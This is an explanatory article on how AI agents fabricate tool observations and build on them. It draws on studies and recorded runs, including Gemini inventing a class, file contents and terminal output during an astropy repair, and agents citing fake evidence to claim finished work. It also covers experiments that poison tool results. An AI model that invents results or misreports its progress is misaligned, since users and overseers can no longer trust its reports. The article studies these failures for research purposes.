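# How AI agents build on results they made up: false observations in an agent's own record and the errors that follow

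## What does it mean for an agent to build on a result it made up?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to run or a file to open. An ordinary program carries out the action and adds the result to the agent's record, the text that the model rereads in full before writing its next action. A result that a tool returns is called an observation. Language models sometimes write text that looks like an observation, such as a test score, the contents of a file, or a confirmation that an email was sent, when no tool has returned anything. This text is a fabricated observation. Once it is in the record, the model rereads it along with the real results at every later step and may base its plans on it.

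### The loop and the record

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex puts the user's request into a prompt with instructions and a list of tools. The model then outputs either an answer to the user or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the Codex program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. Codex's requests are stateless, meaning the server does not rely on anything stored from the previous query, so every query has to include the history so far, with the user's messages, the model's tool calls and their outputs. The text the model reads before it writes is its context. The full sequence of reasoning, actions and results on one task is a trajectory.

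When the history grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, a step developers call compaction. In an early version, the model wrote a summary of the conversation, which became the new input. The model then had only its own account of the original tool outputs.

The model's weights do not change while it works on a task, so this text is its only source of information about the last fifty steps unless it calls a tool again to check the real state of things. This re-observation is usually possible, but it takes a step and the model has to choose to do it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* treats regular contact with the environment as crucial for this reason, and advises that agents get "ground truth" at each step from tool results or from running code.

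*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of a decision-maker that cannot see the true state of its surroundings. The agent keeps a belief state, which stands in for the true state, and updates it after each action. In the paper's notation, the new observation is o = Z(s, b, a), where s is the true state after the action, b the agent's belief and a the action. A fabricated observation goes into the same update, but s played no part in producing it, so the belief changes even though the agent has received no new information about the true state.

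Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, use the plainer terms "record" for everything the agent is shown and "world" for the actual state of the files and databases. Nothing ensures that the record describes the world correctly.

The model may keep generating after its tool call and write the result itself. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites a software issue in which the model continued past the marker that should have returned control to the program. The model may also fill in the missing part of a truncated file, or put an invented fact into notes that it reads later.

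### A constructed example

The following example is invented. A company asks a coding agent to fix the sales tax function in its billing program and then add a refund feature. The program has 41 automated tests.

| Step | What the agent writes | What is true of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A new version of the tax function | The function gives wrong results for negative amounts |
| 7 | "41 tests passed, 0 failed" | The tests never ran; three of them would fail |
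| 8 | A new plan, without debugging and with the refund feature next | The fault is still there |
| 12 | Refund code that calls the tax function | Refunds are negative amounts, so every refund is wrong |
| 20 | A final report: the work is complete and all 41 tests pass | The tests still have not run |

Only step 7 contains a made-up result. The plan at step 8 is what a competent developer would write after actually seeing 41 tests pass, and the refund code may be flawless apart from the function it depends on. A reviewer who checked the plan and the refund code against the record would find nothing wrong.

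### Three effects that people run together

People often say that errors in long agent runs "snowball" or "compound". These words can describe at least three different processes, which need different remedies.

**Carrying forward** means using an earlier false value or claim as a premise in a later step, as in steps 8, 12 and 20. The agent can reason correctly from the false line and still end up with a broken program.

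An arithmetic task makes this easier to measure. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum. The prompt paired common words with numbers, and at each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to the total. Suppose the true total is 52 but the model has written 62. If the next number is 7 and the model writes 69, it has added correctly to a wrong total. The paper's turn accuracy measure counts this turn as correct because it checks only the update from the previous state to the present one. The paper also measures task accuracy, which counts the whole run as failed.

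Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, came close to isolating the effect. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through a ledger and numbered each record. It made no counting errors in 8,000 steps when its record was left unaltered. Serval then changed one of the model's past lines to make the counter ten too high. In all 20 runs, the counter was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model evidently had no difficulty adding one at each step, but it continued from the altered number.

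So the number of wrong lines in an agent's log is a poor measure of how often the agent makes a new error. In another of Serval's conditions, with irrelevant text before every step, 5,072 of 8,000 lines (63%) had a wrong counter, but the chance of a first counting error was only about 0.7% per step. Most of the wrong lines came after the first error, because a wrong counter rarely became correct again.

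**Compounding** is the fall in the chance of an error-free run as the number of steps grows. It happens even if no step has any influence on another. If each step succeeds with probability p, a run of t steps succeeds with probability pᵗ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 20 steps without error in 82% of runs and 100 steps in 37%. Turned round, the formula gives what Sinha and colleagues call the horizon length, the number of steps at which the chance of a clean run drops below a chosen level s:

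H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. A small gain in step accuracy therefore allows much longer tasks. The tax agent's task has twenty steps, so it is subject to compounding even if it never invents a test result.

Sinha and colleagues state that the formula assumes that step accuracy is constant and independent, and that the agent never corrects itself. They offer the formula as an illustration, and the first assumption fails in their own data. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step of the running sum, but more than half of its runs had made an error within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken more than four times as many turns to reach that point, so something made the later turns harder than the early ones.

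One possible explanation for an agent's later errors is **self-conditioning**: earlier errors in its context make new ones more likely, perhaps because language models tend to continue patterns in their context. Another is length alone, since models also get worse as their context grows. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's past answers so that either all of them were correct (a healed history) or a chosen share were wrong (the induced error rate). At the same late turn, the context is about equally long in all conditions, so any difference in accuracy has to come from the errors. In models that answer directly without first writing out their reasoning, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

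A new error in this sense does not follow logically from the old one. Suppose that at step 15 the tax agent also writes that the style checker found no problems, though it never ran the checker. The 41 tests imply nothing about code style, so the agent is not carrying the first error forward. This could be self-conditioning, if the invention at step 7 made the one at step 15 more likely, or the two could equally be independent. We cannot tell which from one trajectory, and several inventions in one log are not by themselves evidence that the first caused the rest.

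To separate these effects in the example, an experimenter could restore the agent to the end of step 7, replace the false line with the true result, "38 passed, 3 failed", and run it from there many times. The agent should plan to debug again, because the false premise is gone. If it also invented style checks less often than in runs that kept the false line, that would suggest self-conditioning, although the comparison would need care because an agent that returns to debugging is also doing a different and longer task. The ordinary rate of slips per step would remain, and only a more reliable model or a shorter task can reduce it.

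### Where the false line came from

The line "41 tests passed, 0 failed" could be false without being a fabrication. The agent might have run the tests, but the test program returned a stored result from last week. The observation would then be wrong, but it would still have come from the tool. Or the test program might have listed only the passes, 16 in one batch and 22 in another, and the agent added them up to 41 instead of 38 and concluded that none had failed. The agent would then have made a calculation error, but it would not have presented its total as tool output.

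Each of these errors takes a different check to catch. A reader with the log can catch the slip by redoing the sum. To catch the stale test result, the reader has to run the test again, because the log contains a real call and a real answer. To catch the fabricated line, the reader only has to look for the call, provided that the log keeps the model's text separate from the tool's output. Codex keeps them separate, and gives each tool call an identifier that also appears on the output the program appends. Other loops keep everything in one stream of text. *ReAct* (2022), the prompting method behind much of agent design, alternates thoughts, actions and observations, and a thought by definition brings nothing back from the environment. If only the word "Observation:" marks a tool's reply, a model can write that word too. Compaction may make invented results even harder to identify, when a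 summary puts them beside real ones.

Published terms do not always follow these distinctions. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested agents on tasks where a tool failed or returned damaged data. In one run, a file read returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added up real numbers correctly but reported total revenue of 32,000 dollars instead of 48,750. Kaynar and colleagues grade this answer as fabricated because their category covers any wrong or unsupported value that an agent asserts as fact. Their overall rate, 17.3% of runs with a faulty tool, is therefore not a rate of invented observations. *AgentRobustBench* goes further and uses "fabricated observation" for a tool that returns plausible but wrong data.

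### What the experiments plant

Most of the controlled evidence concerns false content that experimenters supplied. Sinha et al. and Serval put wrong answers into the model's own past turns, so their studies test something like the slip in calculation. Other studies corrupt the tool results. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) compares performance on the same task with clean and poisoned tool results. In its tests of a GPT model in three agent frameworks, poisoning lowered task success by 26 to 39 percentage points. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tests models on questions they could answer correctly without any tool. When a code-running tool returned a corrupted result, GPT models adopted it on 49 to 60% of those questions.

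Researchers have also counted results that agents really made up, but mostly in cases where the agent took no later step that could build on them. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 agents and found that they reported tool results without having executed any call in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. The proprietary models called no tool in 469 runs. In 462 of these, the model wrote its action and its final answer together, and the program accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the action. *AgentAM* (2026), on an agent for metal 3D printing, reports a similar figure. In 17.5% of the cases in which the model called no tool, it wrote a fake tool result and passed on the values as output, including a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a confidence interval. Made-up results that an agent went on to use appear mainly in logs of particular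 runs. In one such log in *SCOPE* (2025), an agent could not read its files, wrote a "hypothetical" analysis and based its final answer on it.

The evidence comes from two kinds of planted error, each of which partly resembles the "41 tests passed" case. A planted wrong answer appears among the model's own words, while a planted tool result reads as information from outside the model. A fabricated observation has both features, and it is an open question whether a model treats the combination as it treats either one alone.

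Pakhomov and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this case. They stopped an agent just after it had written to a database, restored the database to its state before the write, and left the success message in the record. Two models that continued from this point completed 28% of tasks, compared with 45% when the record held a failure message instead. When the write was left in place, the same success message raised completion from 38% to 49%, so the harm came from the mismatch between the record and the database, not from the message's wording. This is very close to an agent reading "tests passed" when no tests ran. But in the experiment, the message came from a tool and appeared where tool output normally does, and the experimenters made it false by resetting the database.

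## What does this look like in recorded agent runs?

A detailed example comes from Surge AI, which sells human-made training and evaluation data to AI developers. It ran three models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, on a version of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs reported on GitHub, in which the agent can only type shell commands. Professional programmers then reviewed the failed runs. The company published one task to illustrate what it calls "spiraling hallucination loops", and it describes Gemini's run as extreme. The example shows what can happen in a run but not how often, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in the view that models need better training.

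### One repair task, three runs

The bug was in astropy, a Python library for astronomers. Users who saved a table as a web page could specify a number format, such as scientific notation, but the program ignored it and printed every number at full precision. The correct fix adds two lines. One passes the table's columns to the object that handles the data, and the other calls a function that sets their formats. Most of the work is finding out how the existing code fits together.

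Gemini quickly found the right file, html.py, and printed it in the terminal. The file was too long to show in full, so the terminal printed only the beginning and the end, with a warning that a large part was missing. The output included two relevant lines, but not the names of the class and method they belonged to. Gemini wrote that it had reviewed the code and that the Html class inherits from a class called BaseWriter. It had the right class and method, probably because it had seen astropy in training, but it had made up BaseWriter.

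Over the next turns, Gemini gave the invented class a method and then wrote out the method's code, as if copying from a second file, core.py. It had tried to read core.py too, but the terminal had again cut the relevant part. The invented code called a function named get_str_vals. Astropy has a function with that name, but it takes different arguments and does something else. Gemini planned to call it from html.py.

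| What Gemini wrote | What it had actually seen | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| The Html class inherits from BaseWriter | A file with its middle missing | Credited BaseWriter with the code that applies formats |
| The code of a BaseWriter method | A second file without the relevant part | Took the call to get_str_vals from it as the repair |
| Terminal output that put the target line at 365, 364 and 362 | Nothing, because no command had run | Settled on line 362, when the real line was 440 |

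The terminal output is a fabricated observation in the strict sense, because Gemini wrote both the commands and the replies inside a single block of reasoning. The method's code comes close to one, since Gemini presented it as the contents of a file. The claim about BaseWriter is a guess that Gemini stated as a finding.

The false line number was the easiest of these to correct. After an error, Gemini ran a real search, which placed the code around lines 414 to 443, and it accepted the result but kept the planned repair. When it tested the repair, Python reported that get_str_vals takes one argument and had received two. Gemini didn't open the function's definition, which would have shown how many arguments it takes. Instead, it speculated that some other code had altered the function, and it later made up terminal output again.

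Several of Gemini's next attempts failed with Python indentation errors. Gemini blamed its editing commands and repeatedly wrote that the logic of the repair was sound. It could not have learned from these errors that the logic was wrong, because a correct repair with bad indentation produces the same message. Gemini gave up after 39 turns and 693 changed lines. In its last message, it still called the logic clear and blamed the editing.

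Claude also assumed inheritance relationships that do not exist in astropy. When its code crashed, it investigated the real code and found the correct fix. GPT-5 noticed that part of the file was missing, read it before writing anything, and solved the task on its first attempt. Surge AI describes these two runs briefly, without the individual steps, so it is unclear which error prompted Claude to investigate or what it reread. With one run per model, we also cannot tell how much was luck, since Gemini might have printed the missing lines on another attempt.

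### When summaries replace the record

Gemini's run on astropy lasted 39 turns, but an agent that runs for thousands of turns depends on repeated compaction. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes one such agent, which Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built on Gemini to play Pokémon Blue. Every 100 turns, a summary replaces the list of the agent's actions, and every 1,000 turns the agent compresses the existing summaries. It also keeps a list of three main goals and several lesser ones, such as contingency plans.

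A false belief can therefore persist in more than one place. Suppose Gemini wrongly concludes that a character in the game wants a certain object. The conclusion may go into a summary, while the turns that would show where it came from disappear. Gemini may also turn the conclusion into a goal and pursue it without any mention of the evidence. That goal would remain even if the summary were corrected.

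Zhang's program, rather than the model, records each part of the map once the player has explored it, and takes the type of terrain from the game's memory. Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini criticises the play and tries to point out hallucinations. But Google states that this critic reads the same context as the player. It can compare a claim with the current screen, but for events hundreds of turns back it has only the same summaries.

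### How often do runs go wrong this way?

The larger collections of agent runs include counts of categories that overlap to varying degrees with fabricated observations that led to failure, but no count of those observations themselves.

Sinha and colleagues looked for signs of self-conditioning outside their running-sum task. They used failed runs that another research group had annotated, from three benchmarks: GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants; ALFWorld, a text game about household chores; and WebShop, a simulated online shop. They read each annotation to find failures attributed to the agent repeating an earlier mistake until the run failed. Some matching labels were for agents that misjudged their progress because of their own earlier output, or that noticed a failure but blamed the wrong cause. By their estimate, roughly 20% of the GAIA failures, 48% of the ALFWorld failures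 and 33% of the WebShop failures were similar to self-conditioning.

"Similar" is a broad category here. One WebShop annotation describes an agent that endlessly reworded its search and paged through irrelevant results. The agent may have been continuing a pattern in its context, or it may have had no better idea. An agent that overestimates its progress because of an earlier false note is instead carrying an error forward. An ALFWorld annotation comes closer to this, describing a memory note that left out what the agent had done and seen, which "set a precedent" for all the later notes. Sinha and colleagues warn that judging which steps are correct in these tasks is subjective, and give this as a reason to prefer a controlled experiment. The percentages are best read as a sign that repeated mistakes are common in failed runs.

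*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct count of false claims being carried forward, in agents that research a question on the web and write a report. The researchers split the agents' runs into individual claims and planned actions, and checked them with an automated pipeline. They use "propagation" for a planned action that looks reasonable in itself but builds on an earlier hallucinated claim, such as a search for the later work of a scientist whom the agent had wrongly credited with a discovery.

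Such actions were rare, accounting for 0.2% to 1.8% of all planned actions in the five agents whose planning was visible. The questions were also difficult. Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the 100 because two other agents had hallucinated most on them, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer.

False claims themselves were much more common. About 10 to 15% of the agents' claims had no support in anything they had retrieved. The two figures are compatible because many claims appear in the final report, after which the agent plans nothing more. The propagation measure also leaves out later summaries that repeat an earlier false claim. A small share of actions can still affect a larger share of reports, since one misdirected search may be enough to spoil the answer.

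Zhan and colleagues also linked errors into chains, including cases where one false claim implies another. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run. These chains are weaker evidence that one error caused the next, because two related false claims can both come from the same misread web page.

### Does the invention come before the failure?

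In the astropy run, Gemini failed because it had invented code. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that agents often fail first and invent things afterwards. The study covers 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The runs came from seven models, each in three agent programs, and 1,184 of them failed. A language model drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels.

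The annotators marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, which in hindsight determined the failure; lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course; and the first visible sign that something had gone wrong. In half of the failed runs, the decisive error came by step 7. The corresponding figures were about step 12 for lock-in and about step 16 for the first visible sign. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

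Within a single run, lock-in usually came sooner than these figures suggest. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, although 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps. Lock-in describes what the agent did, so it does not prove that recovery was impossible.

In one run, GPT-5 had to find a code repository, move into its folder and build a website there. At step 2, the command to change folders failed without an error message, and GPT-5 assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, where it then wrote every page of the site. The first visible sign of the error came at step 23, when the version-control program git reported that the folder was not a repository.

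The most common cause of decisive errors, at 30.7%, was a false premise, Zhao and colleagues' term for an assumption about the task or the system that the agent never checked. In their example, Gemini tried to run sudo, a program that grants administrator rights, but the program was not found. Gemini concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder the task required. It created the folder somewhere else and then checked the access settings there. Those settings were correct, so a real observation appeared to confirm that the work was done, although the folder was in the wrong place.

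In these steps, GPT-5 misread an empty tool result and Gemini misread an error message. Neither agent made up a result, but their later steps look much like those that follow a made-up one.

In 26% of the failed runs, the agent used fake evidence to claim that it had results or had finished the task. The fabrication began at or after lock-in in 84% of these cases, and the median starting point was the lock-in step itself. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure rather than a cause of it.

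That conclusion is probably right for many runs, but I would not extend it to all invented results, for two reasons.

The 26% figure covers only fabricated success. An agent that invents a class such as BaseWriter early in a run has not claimed to be finished, so annotators would more likely record a false premise. The definition of lock-in also makes the order of events unclear. If an agent that is still debugging falsely writes that all tests passed, stops looking for the fault and never recovers, lock-in occurs at that line at the latest. The fabrication would then coincide with lock-in even if it was what ended the agent's chance to recover.

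### When the environment answers back

An agent's false belief is easier to correct when it makes the next command fail. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that refer to things that do not exist, such as a missing file, or a component called "env" when the real name is "Env". The paper calls this hallucinated tool use, which can mislead because the model gets the call wrong but the tool's result is real.

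In 4,398 runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, they confirmed 9,595 such calls, about 8% of all tool calls. At least one occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones, so a run can still succeed despite a mistake of this kind.

Shan and colleagues then followed 1,606 episodes from the first bad call. They counted an episode as recovered when the agent successfully ran the command it had intended, with the correct name or path. The agent recovered in 1,120 episodes, after a median of 3 steps. In the other 486 (30.3%), it never retried the command, continued for a median of 18 more steps, and failed the task.

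The 30.3% is not a general rate, because the sample had about four times as many failed runs as successful ones. The sample also left out errors from the agent's file editor, because agents rarely repeat the same editor command after an error. An agent that drops a command may have a good reason to try something else, so the failure to retry did not necessarily cause the task to fail.

The command-line runs show a similar split. The agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs, and Zhao and colleagues found that a successful recovery took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for a failed attempt. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). But the agent responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Part of this gap may come from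 the measure, since in many failed runs recovery became impossible within a step or so of the decisive error, which left the agent little time to respond.

An agent can also respond to errors and still fail because it looks for the cause in the wrong place. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent spent most of its steps after lock-in repairing the wrong problem, for a median of 21 steps. Gemini's struggle with indentation in the astropy task fits this description.

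An agent's chance of correcting its mistake therefore depends heavily on what the error message is about. An import error includes the name of the missing component, so the agent knows what to look up. GPT-5 learned exactly what was wrong from git's error message, but only after it had built the whole website. When an agent makes up the reply to its own command, it may get no error message. An agent that has written "41 tests passed" has no failed command to respond to, and the error may become apparent only when something else depends on the faulty code.

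### Finding the first wrong step

To learn how often fabricated observations cause failures, researchers would have to identify the step where each run went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well people and models can do this. Its benchmark has 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, averaging 7.6 steps each. In 443 of them, the agent reached a wrong answer that looked plausible.

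They define the responsible step by a thought experiment. Take a run τ with the wrong answer y(τ), replace step t with a correct version, and let the agent continue from there. Call the new run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. If y* is the true answer, the steps that could have saved the run are

H(τ) = { t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y* }

and the responsible step is the earliest one in this set.

In the invented tax example, the definition makes step 6, where the agent wrote the faulty tax function, the responsible step. Writing the function correctly would probably have saved the run. Replacing the made-up test result at step 7 with the real one would probably have saved it too, but step 6 came first. Because the agent would probably have caught the fault if it had run the tests, this example shows that a count based on the earliest cause can miss fabrications that let an ordinary mistake go uncorrected.

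The annotators traced each error back to its origin, using a fixed definition, the correct answers, and model-written solutions. Before discussion, they agreed on whether the run was hallucinated in 98.9% of cases, but on which step was responsible in only 77.9%.

Models did much worse. When they read the whole run at once, the best of 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on errors in tool use, which include missing calls and wrong arguments. Liu and colleagues suggest that these errors are hard to locate because the judge has to work out the state of the environment. Accuracy also fell on longer runs. Three models averaged 29.9% on runs of up to five steps and 11.4% on runs of eleven or more, and eleven steps is still short for a coding agent.

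These scores are for difficult cases, since Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four judge models fully agreed. GPT-5's score as a judge improved from 32.7% to 42.7% when it received the run one step at a time, but this used more than three times as much text.

Judging a run in progress is harder in another way, because the consequences have not appeared yet. Zhao and colleagues gave a model only the first part of each run and asked whether the run had already locked in. When the model flagged a run as locked in, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the locked-in cases when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. It rarely flagged a run before lock-in.

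Another approach is to carry out the thought experiment for real. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026)

 describes such a test on 47 recorded coding runs, with a median length of 75 steps. The method restarts the agent from different points in a run and measures how often it still succeeds. A sharp fall between two points locates the step that lost the task. Applied to a fabricated observation, it would show whether the agent's chances dropped when the false line entered the record.

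In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, close to the early onset in the command-line runs. Four runs were lost within the first five steps, and none was lost only at the last step. In 40 of the 47 runs, an explicit sign of failure appeared after the agent's first edit to the code. In the other seven, the agent failed silently, usually by submitting a repair that did not fix the fault.

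## Why does a model believe and imitate its own earlier output?

The tax agent plans its next steps from a test result that it made up, and it may then invent a style check too. These two behaviours probably have different causes. The agent relies on the made-up result because the model treats its own text as evidence about the world, and it invents the style check because the model continues the pattern of a record that contains errors. There is an exact mathematical account of the first cause, but there are few direct tests of it in language models. More experiments support the second, although most of them use false examples that the experimenters wrote.

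### Taking one's own text as evidence

A language model learns from text that people and other programs wrote. In that text, a line such as "41 tests passed" nearly always comes from a test program that has run, so it is good evidence that the code works. When the model writes the same line itself, the line is no longer evidence about the code. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call it self-delusion when a model ignores this difference.

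They explain it with a puzzle. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. In those records, the prize is always in the box the expert opened. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. The expert opened each box equally often, so the model picks one at random. If it then treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in the box it picked, although the correct probability is still one half.

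To avoid the delusion, the model has to treat its own output as an intervention. Conditioning on a piece of text means working out what the world must be like for that text to have appeared in the usual way. Treating the text as an intervention means accepting that it is there, but drawing no conclusion about what caused it. Let θ be the unknown state of the world, a the model's own output, and o what the model observes afterwards. Conditioning gives

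P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

and intervening, written do(a), gives

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to 1. The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the text would appear if θ were true. The last factor is in both formulas, so the model does not ignore its own actions altogether. An agent that deletes a file should expect the file to be gone. It just shouldn't take the deletion as proof that the file was useless.

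In the tax example, θ is whether the code is sound. Suppose the agent puts this at 0.5 before step 7, and a real test run would print "41 tests passed" with probability 0.95 if the code is sound and 0.05 if it is faulty. An agent that reads its line as a real observation gets

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

An agent that reads the line as its own output keeps its probability at 0.5, which already accounts for any good reasons it had to expect a pass, such as what it saw in the code. An agent that mistakes the line for a real test result makes a larger error if the line appears again, for example in a summary, and it counts the repeat as a second, independent test run. Its probability then rises to 0.9025 / 0.905, or about 0.997.

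The false line also weakens the effect of a real test. Suppose the agent finally runs the tests and they fail. Sound code fails them with probability 0.05, and faulty code with probability 0.95.

| How the agent treats the made-up line | Probability that the code is sound | The same after a real test run fails |
|---|---|---|
| As its own output | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| As one real test run | 0.95 | 0.5 |
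| As two independent test runs | 0.997 | 0.95 |

One invented test pass exactly cancels one real failure, so an agent that has counted the invented pass twice would still be 95% confident in code that has just failed its tests.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated the effect over many steps. An imitator played a slot machine with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert it imitated chose the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one run with conditioning, the imitator pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times, although arm 1 was the best.

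The imitator kept pulling arm 3 despite losing because even a losing pull doubled the odds it gave to arm 3 being best, compared with any other arm. The pull itself multiplied those odds by 6 (0.6 / 0.1), because the expert would rarely have pulled arm 3 if another arm were best. The loss then divided them by 3 (0.75 / 0.25). Of the other two runs with conditioning, one mostly stayed on arm 2 and one found arm 1. In all three runs with intervention, the imitator was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end.

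This simulation did not use a language model. Ortega and colleagues argue that the result also applies to language models because a model processes its own words and the user's words as the same kind of symbol. They illustrate this with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food assistant keeps returning to cheeseburgers after the user has told it twice that the menu is tacos.

A delusion can arise only when the context leaves θ uncertain. If the context settles θ, the two formulas give the same answer, and if the context is very informative, they nearly do. In the running-sum task that Sinha and colleagues used, the prompt contains every number the model needs, so an ideal predictor could always work out the true total and would not be misled by its earlier answer. A coding agent, by contrast, cannot know the test results until it runs the tests. The theory therefore fits fabricated observations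 better than it fits the running-sum task, the best-known experiment on self-conditioning.

The theory also describes a model that has only learned to predict recorded text. Ortega and colleagues show that a model can learn to treat its own actions as interventions if an expert's choices correct it during training. Developers now train agents partly on the outcomes of the agents' own actions. This training may have a similar effect, but the theory gives no way to estimate how much delusion would remain.

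### Continuing the pattern of the record

In ordinary training, a model predicts each next word from real text, but in use it predicts from text that it wrote itself, which may contain kinds of mistakes that the training text did not. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. According to Sinha and colleagues, Ranzato and colleagues responded in 2015 by training language models with reinforcement learning, so that the models would encounter their own mistakes during training and learn to correct them.

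Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving from an expert's example, gives an idea of how costly the mismatch can be. Suppose a learner makes a mistake on 1% of steps while it is on roads that the expert used. Its first mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went, where its training is no guide, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that if the learner errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert reaches, and each step costs at most 1, then over T steps its expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most

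T²ε

If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the figure would be Tε. The extra T appears because a mistake can happen at any of T steps and can make up to T steps wrong. With an ε of 1% and no recovery, a run of 20 steps contains about 2 wrong steps on average, and a run of 40 about 7. If errors were independent, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

The bound describes the worst case, so it does not show that agents' errors grow this fast in practice. It also does not explain why the later steps go wrong, since carrying a single error forward, as in Serval's counting task, produces the same growth in wrong lines.

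Delusion can occur without exposure bias. In DAgger, an imitation learning method, the expert says what to do in situations that the learner's own actions led to. Ortega and colleagues point out that this helps less and less as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. A delusion remains even in a perfect predictor, because the expert knew something that the learner does not.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model may produce more errors because it learns from those already in its record. Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in their prompt, an ability called in-context learning, and wrong answers in the record could serve as such examples. This is close to the opposite of the exposure-bias account, in which a record full of errors harms the model because it is unfamiliar. Sinha and colleagues describe the result as a drift towards a personality that makes errors,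 and they offer the link to in-context learning as "a possible explanation" without testing it.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how an accurate predictor of text could drift in this way. Suppose 95% of records come from careful authors, who get 1% of entries wrong, and 5% come from careless authors, who get 30% wrong. The predicted error rate for the first entry is about 2.5%. After one wrong entry, the probability that the author is careless rises to 61%, and the predicted error rate for the next entry rises to about 19%. This inference is correct if someone else wrote the record, but a predictor that wrote the record itself makes the same mistake as in the two-box example, with the author's carelessness as the hidden variable. Imitation and delusion would then have the same cause, but neither Ortega's nor Sinha's work establishes that models work this way.

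### What happens inside the model

If a model errs because unfamiliar text confuses it, its errors should be haphazard, but if it errs because it imitates what it has seen, it should repeat the same kind of error.

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models a series of text classification examples in which every label was wrong in a consistent way. For instance, every sport might be labelled "animal". The models became less accurate. On tasks with more than two labels, where a wrong answer need not fit the false pattern, GPT-J, an early open model, copied the pattern more and more often. After 40 examples, it chose the label that fitted the pattern about twice as often as at the start.

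A model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can read a provisional answer after each one. In the early layers, these answers were about equally accurate whether the examples were true or false. Past a certain depth, which in GPT-J was between layers 13 and 14 on nearly every dataset, false examples made the answers less accurate. When Halawi and colleagues switched off GPT-J's later layers, its average accuracy with false examples rose from 37% to 48%, while its accuracy with true ones fell by less than two points.

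They traced much of the effect to a few attention heads, the components that bring information forward from earlier text. These heads retrieved the labels of similar past examples and made the model more likely to output them. Removing five heads, about 1% of the total, narrowed the gap between true and false examples by 38.9% on average. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a later study of sums whose answers are all off by one, identifies two more groups of heads that help process false examples.

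An agent's record usually contains far more true lines than false ones, but even a single false example can mislead a model. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, tested four models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to work out from a few examples which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for. One false example lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average across the tasks, and it still lowered accuracy when it appeared alongside seven true ones. When the false example turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the false example's rule in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B.

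Jiao and colleagues found traces of both rules in the middle layers. The models settled on one rule only in the late layers, where some attention heads reduced the support for the true rule. Switching off a few heads improved performance by more than 10%. The position of the false example also mattered, although every example was equally informative. This suggests that the model does not simply count the examples supporting each rule.

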